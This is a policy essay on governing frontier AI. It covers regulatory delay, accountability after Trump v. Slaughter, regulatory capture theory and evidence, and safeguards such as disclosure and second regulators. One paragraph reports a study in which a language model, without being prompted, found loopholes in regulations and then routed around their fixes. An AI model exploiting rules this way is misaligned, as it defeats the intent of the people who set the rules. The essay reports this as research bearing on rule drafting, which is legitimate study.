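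How much harm a delay does also depends on what the law allows in the meantime. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide by asking for more evidence of its safety. Thousands of babies in other countries had severe birth defects, while American cases were few because the company could not sell the drug without approval. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer doesn't need approval to release a model, so a slow decision leaves the public exposed to the model's risks.

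These cases suggest moving quickly on duties that are easy to reverse, such as incident reporting, and more slowly on rules that commit an industry to one technique or measurement. A temporary rule can cover an urgent danger while the agency looks for a better measure, but officials have to be willing to let the rule lapse.

### AI as drafter and loophole finder

AI can shorten some of these delays. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, aiming to have a rule ready for White House review within 30 days. If a federal agency cut the six months of preparation in the example to one month, its ordinary rule would take effect in July 2028 instead of December. The agency would still have to wait for comments, answer the serious ones and satisfy the White House. Companies can also use AI to write more and longer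 objections, which could use up part of the time saved.

Language models also make gaps easier to find. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues found that a small open model rediscovered about 61 percent of known loopholes in past regulations without being told to look for them. When the researchers closed loopholes, the model found ways around the new wording.

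An agency could run the same search on its own draft rule and fix the worst gaps before publishing it, while changes are still easy. But companies can keep searching after the rule is final, perhaps with a stronger model than the agency has. A company can exploit a gap the day it finds it, and the agency could need another year or more to close it.

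## Accountability and regulatory capture

A fast, expert body can still serve the wrong people. Whether anyone can stop it depends on who can demand reasons for its decision, who can overturn the decision, and who can remove the people who made it.

| Body | Who can demand reasons | Who can overturn the decision | Who can remove the decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agency | Anyone who comments on a proposed rule; the courts | The courts; Congress, by passing a law | The president |
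| European Commission | The European Parliament; the Court of Justice | The Court of Justice; for delegated acts, Parliament or the Council | Parliament, by dismissing the whole Commission |
| US federal judge | The parties, on appeal | A higher court; Congress, by rewriting the statute | Congress, by impeachment |
| European standards committee | The national standards bodies that vote on its drafts; the Commission | The Commission, by refusing or withdrawing legal effect | The organisations that sent the experts |
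| FINRA | The SEC; firms that it disciplines | The SEC, then the courts | Member firms, for industry governors; the SEC, for serious misconduct |

Agencies, courts and standards bodies differ in how well they explain their decisions. A federal agency must answer every significant objection to a proposed rule, and judges usually explain their rulings in writing, but an American jury normally gives no reasons for its verdict. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from federal agencies, but it does not apply to FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, because FINRA is a private company. A standards committee replies to comments from national standards bodies, but outsiders seldom see the discussion.

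Many statutes once let a single house of Congress cancel an agency decision by vote, a power known as the legislative veto. The House of Representatives used it to cancel immigration officials' decision not to deport Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya who had overstayed his visa. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law, which requires approval by both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a presidential veto.

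Since 1996 the Congressional Review Act has given Congress a faster procedure for passing laws that overturn new agency rules. Congress used it once before 2017, then 16 times in 2017 and 2018. After a rejection, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorises it. If Congress rejected an AI agency's rule on reporting break-ins, the gap in the statute could remain long after the members who voted for the rejection had left office. In the EU, either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act on its own. These vetoes don't help when an agency has decided not to act.

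### Removal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 90 years Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, is run by five commissioners. Its statute let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the protection was unconstitutional.

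Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the power to dismiss officials helps keep them accountable. He reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters, and that the public knows whom to blame when one person is in charge. He also doubted that independence had produced expert government, because commissioners whom the president cannot dismiss may just become more obedient to Congress.

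Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent objected that the Constitution does not mention removal and that independent commissions go back to 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) points out that Congress created many agencies on the assumption that they would have some independence from the White House. Congress might never have given them such broad powers otherwise.

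In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from dismissal because of the central bank's distinct history. A new AI commission would have no such history. If it wrote binding rules, judged cases or sued companies, it would exercise executive power, and Congress probably could not protect its members from dismissal.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to act. At least one member of the other party would have to agree to each rule. But the president could fire both members of the other party and leave their seats empty. The commission would then be unable to act, which would suit companies that wanted no rules.

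*Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so it does not affect New York's DIGIT or the EU's AI Office. New York's governor can already replace the head of the department that contains DIGIT. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole and by a two-thirds majority, a step far too drastic for one bad decision about an AI model.

Independence and democratic control protect the public against different dangers. Suppose an AI regulator wants to delay the release of a model whose developer is close to the president. Commissioners with secure jobs can insist on the delay, but they may give in if the president can fire them at will. Job security becomes a problem, however, if the commissioners have grown too close to the industry, because voters may have to wait years for their terms to end. A new president who could dismiss them at will could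 replace them immediately.

The risk of the president putting pressure on the regulator seems greater than usual for frontier AI. Only a few companies are involved, and their leaders already deal with the president directly, as they did when they signed the voluntary accord in September. With the president's support, a company may not need to persuade the regulator.

### What counts as capture

Accusations of capture are easy to make, because almost any decision pleases somebody. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a high standard of proof. Someone who alleges capture should define the public interest in a way others can test and dispute, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and caused an appreciable part of it. Neither a motive nor a benefit to companies is sufficient proof.

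Suppose an agency proposes 30 days of outside testing before a developer may release a model, then cuts the period to 10 days when developers object. Regulatory capture is one of at least five possible explanations.

The developers lobbied, but lobbying often fails to influence a decision or simply tells officials something they needed to know.

The officials may share the developers' outlook, perhaps because both groups studied at the same universities and worked for the same companies. The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for cases where regulators come to share the industry's view of the public interest. Carpenter and Moss accept the term only if the companies set out to shape that view for their own benefit and the result harmed the public.

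The agency may also depend on the developers for information. If only the developers know how long a test takes, even officials who are entirely loyal to the public may have to accept the developers' figure. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that in very complex fields, a rule biased towards the industry can still be better for the public than a ban or no rule at all.

Finally, the developers may have been right. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers blamed pressure from existing stations that wanted no competitors. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer study found no sign of improper influence by the stations. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio makers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and reception clear.

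The public interest is the hardest part of the test to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the aims of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works well when a regulator ignores a clear duty, but much less well when it fills a gap in a statute. A less complete law gives companies more room to influence its meaning and makes that influence harder to prove.

A legislative committee linked the narrowing of SB 53's incident list to opponents' concerns. The narrowing is fairly strong evidence of a change in the industry's favour, and the committee's remark is some evidence of what caused it. But the legislators may have believed that too many minor reports would overwhelm officials, or that the governor would veto a stricter bill, as he had vetoed SB 1047. One bill is also too little to show that an industry "consistently or repeatedly" gets its way. New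 York's retreat on the RAISE Act strengthens the suspicion of capture but doesn't prove it.

### Stigler's theory and its critics

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that capture is normal. He wrote that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state has a power to coerce that no company has. An industry may want the state to use that power to subsidize it, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices.

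An industry often gains more from keeping out competitors than from a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. Stigler's example was the American limit on oil imports, which raised consumers' costs by at least $5 billion a year. A cash payment could have given the oil companies the same benefit for about half that amount, but existing refiners would have had to share it with new ones. Such policies persist because each consumer loses too little to bother studying them, while a few companies gain enough to organise and pay for a campaign.

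Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were then taking freight from the railways, mostly on short journeys. He found stricter limits in states where the average rail journey was shorter, and looser ones where farmers owned more trucks or the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half the variation among the 48 states. He concluded that the limits followed the political interests of railways and farmers.

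The same figures can also be explained without regulatory capture. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that states with long rail journeys may have had fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. The economist Roger Noll made the more general objection that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some, whether or not those winners caused the regulation.

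Events also went against the strongest version of the theory. Within about a decade of Stigler's article, Congress and federal agencies opened airlines, trucking and telecommunications to more competition. Meanwhile, American environmental law expanded despite objections from business. Sam Peltzman, an economist who built on Stigler's work, proposed a model in 1976 in which politicians seek support from consumers as well as companies, so neither group gets everything it wants. His model is more realistic, but it makes the theory harder to disprove.

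Writers on AI have taken up Stigler's argument. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the danger of capture as an argument against a central government regulator, and adds that capture can happen without corruption.

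But an industry can also want less regulation. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where companies get regulators or legislators to weaken rules or enforcement against the public interest, and they suspect this is now more common than the capture Stigler described. In AI, a costly licence for every developer would fit Stigler's theory, since large companies could afford it and new rivals could not. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't fit it well, because they put their heaviest duties on the largest developers. The changes to these laws that most deserve suspicion, such as lower fines and fewer reports, weakened them. If AI companies are more likely to weaken regulation than to acquire it, leaving AI without a regulator doesn't protect against their influence, because they may have asked for exactly that.

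### The evidence on influence over AI rules

Public comments leave the best records. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied 40 rules that four federal agencies had made with little public attention, and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final text. The study could detect influence on particular rules, but not whether the changes were bad for the public, since businesses may have been pointing out real mistakes.

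*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Love of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies discuss comments, particularly those from well-resourced groups, partly to build a record that will stand up in court. Counting how often an agency mentions a company therefore exaggerates the company's influence.

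Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For a given length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. These findings do not support some scholars' fear of "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match.

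The study measured what people sent in and not what the agencies did with it, so it provides little evidence about the outcome. It also left out 10,452 short comments, about 80 percent of them from individuals. The researchers used an AI model to extract the citations, and about a fifth of what it extracted did not match a human reader's markings. A larger limitation is that companies can make their most important arguments in private meetings.

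Interviews can reveal some of that private activity. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three co-authors asked 17 experts on AI policy how companies might capture American regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics and nine information management. The experts worried mostly about weak or absent regulation, which fits corrosive capture better than Stigler's theory. Such interviews are useful for finding out how influence might work, but 17 people's impressions cannot establish how often it succeeds.

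In Europe, the argument has centred on who sits on the standards committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, which later complained to the European Ombudsman, reported in January 2025 that 55 percent of the 143 members it could identify on the EU's AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Civil society had a much smaller share. Just Security notes that industry members of such committees have an incentive to keep specifications loose, because vague standards are easier to meet.

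However, the number of committee members who work for companies does not show how much influence companies had on a standard. National standards bodies cast the formal votes on a European standard, and many people who know how to test an AI system work for companies. Comparing successive drafts with the changes each member requested would give better evidence, but outsiders have no general right to see those records.

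Most complaints about the EU's code of practice were about access. In 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that AI developers had their own workshops with the experts drafting the code, while most other participants had fewer chances to speak. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act also protested in March that a draft made it voluntary to assess some risks to fundamental rights.

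Separate meetings with developers were not necessarily improper, because the code would bind them and they knew what was feasible. But unequal access makes it more likely that the drafters heard the developers' objections in more detail than the other side's. Meta's refusal to sign and the code's requirement to look for risks to fundamental rights nevertheless suggest that the industry did not simply get the text it wanted.

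Political spending on AI regulation has grown quickly. Leading the Future, an American political group that favours light national rules over separate state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target, chosen in November 2025, was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI safeguards.

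These sums predate most of the 2026 campaign. They are good evidence that companies and investors want to influence who writes AI law, but they do not show that any legislator changed a vote. Attacking a bill's sponsor may still frighten other legislators, even if the sponsor wins. Anthropic's donation also shows that AI companies don't all want the same thing. A critic could say that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its rivals, but that accusation would need the same proof as any other.

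### Is a captured regulator better than none?

Pistor and Xu argue that capture is a secondary concern, because abolishing a captured regulator leaves the gap in the law open. What happened to three regulators after scandals or long criticism gives this argument mixed support.

The US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled airline routes and fares. By 1971, according to Stigler, it had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss think it may be the American case closest to proven capture, though even there the evidence of what the airlines did is incomplete. Congress loosened the controls from 1978 and closed the board at the end of 1984. Abolishing it left no dangerous gap, because competition could set fares without a regulator and a separate agency continued to supervise safety.

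The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling, had a reputation for being close to oil companies. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the government broke up the agency and gave its safety work to a new body. France replaced its medicines regulator in 2012, after it had left the drug Mediator on sale for years despite warnings that it damaged heart valves. Neither government considered leaving oil rigs or medicines unsupervised. These cases support Pistor and Xu's argument. Frontier AI is more like medicines than air fares, because competition does not protect people outside the market from a dangerous model.

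The opposing view is that a captured regulator can be worse than none because it makes harmful conduct look acceptable. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would help protect the railways from hostile laws. Critics of regulation have quoted the letter ever since, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it records one lawyer's prediction and does not prove that the commission behaved that way.

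Moss and Carpenter offer a way to compare the two positions. If a regulation has benefits *B*, costs *K* and a loss from capture *C*, the public gains *B − K − C*. Capture is weak if the public still gains enough for the regulation to be worth having, and strong if it does not. In an invented case, an AI regulator without any capture would prevent $900 million of damage a year, at a cost of $300 million to the public and the industry:

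- If capture causes it to miss $200 million of that damage, the public still gains $400 million a year and should try to repair the regulator.
- If capture makes it useless, the public loses $300 million a year and should replace or abolish it.

Olney's argument adds another loss to *C*, because without the useless regulator the legislature might have passed a better law or customers might have been more careful. This loss is hard to measure, but it should be largest when a regulator can stop others from acting. Before the 2008 financial crisis, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised, so borrowers at those banks lost protection that their states had tried to give them.

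A weak federal AI body could do similar damage if its approval overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act, or gave developers a defence against lawsuits. If its approval had neither effect, states, courts and other countries would still be free to act, even if the body were badly captured. Pistor and Xu are therefore right that capture does not remove the need for someone to fill gaps in statutes. But legislatures should take capture into account when deciding how much protection from other laws the body's approval gives developers.

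### Comparing the safeguards

Proposals for an AI version of FINRA usually rely on a board that mixes industry and independent directors as a safeguard. Mark's proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum would give every member company a seat, alongside independent directors whom the supervising agency approves. He argues that AI companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a board would at least make their influence formal and public. But companies could still lobby the agency and Congress. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities gradually move towards the industry's. A two-year ban on working for a developer after leaving the board would help, but it would also deter some of the few people who understand frontier models.

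Public or other neutral funding removes the threat that an industry will stop paying, but it also exposes an agency to political pressure, since a legislature can cut its budget after a large employer complains. A compulsory fee fixed by statute for several years avoids both problems better than voluntary contributions or yearly budgets. Nguyen and colleagues also propose putting model access and several years of funding in the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

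Disclosure takes little effort and makes every other safeguard work better. An agency could publish a list of its meetings with developers, the drafts they commented on and the changes it made afterwards. This would give researchers much of the evidence they lack about the EU's standards committee. But disclosure works best when people pay attention to it. A study of American mine safety that Moss and Carpenter discuss found that inspectors became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. People should be reading an AI agency's disclosures before a disaster happens.

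Outside groups can supply some of that attention if they have rights and money. A right to comment is of limited use to a charity with two staff when a developer can send 20 lawyers. Moss and Carpenter report that consumer representation programmes work best when the representatives are expert, widely seen as legitimate and in agreement on what they want. Consumer groups might agree on refunds for faulty AI products, but groups concerned with AI disagree on basic matters, such as whether to put catastrophic risk or discrimination first. A statute could reserve separate seats and grants for several kinds of group.

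A right to sue gives outsiders more power than a right to comment. Federal judges hold their posts for life, which makes them harder to capture than most regulators. But a group can sue only if it has a personal stake that the law recognises, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that has not happened. A statute could let outside groups formally petition the agency for a rule and require the agency to answer with reasons within 90 days. If the agency refused, a court could then at least review its reasons.

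Expiry dates make a regulator justify its rules again, which is useful against the kind of capture Stigler described. They can make corrosive capture easier, because a company that dislikes a rule only has to prevent its renewal. It is safer to put expiry dates on exemptions and legal protections, so that the companies that benefit have to argue for keeping them. A duty to report incidents should continue until someone repeals it.

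A second body able to act is probably the most useful safeguard against capture in AI regulation, because it works even if the first body is captured. Economists have argued that separate regulators are harder to win over, since a company must reach an understanding with each and none has all the information needed for a secret deal. The existing American version is a White House office that reviews major federal rules. It mostly looks at rules that agencies want to issue, so it is better at catching an excessive rule than a missing one. Two scholars whose work Moss and Carpenter discuss propose that it also examine agencies' failures to act.

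Dividing power can also weaken oversight. If two weak regulators compete for the same few engineers, both may rely on the companies' explanations, and each may assume that the other is watching. But the second regulator doesn't need its own laboratory. New York could give its attorney general copies of the risk summaries that DIGIT receives, and the power to demand a decision if DIGIT has done nothing about a serious warning after 60 days. The attorney general is elected separately from the governor, so a developer would have to win over two officials with separate careers to protect.
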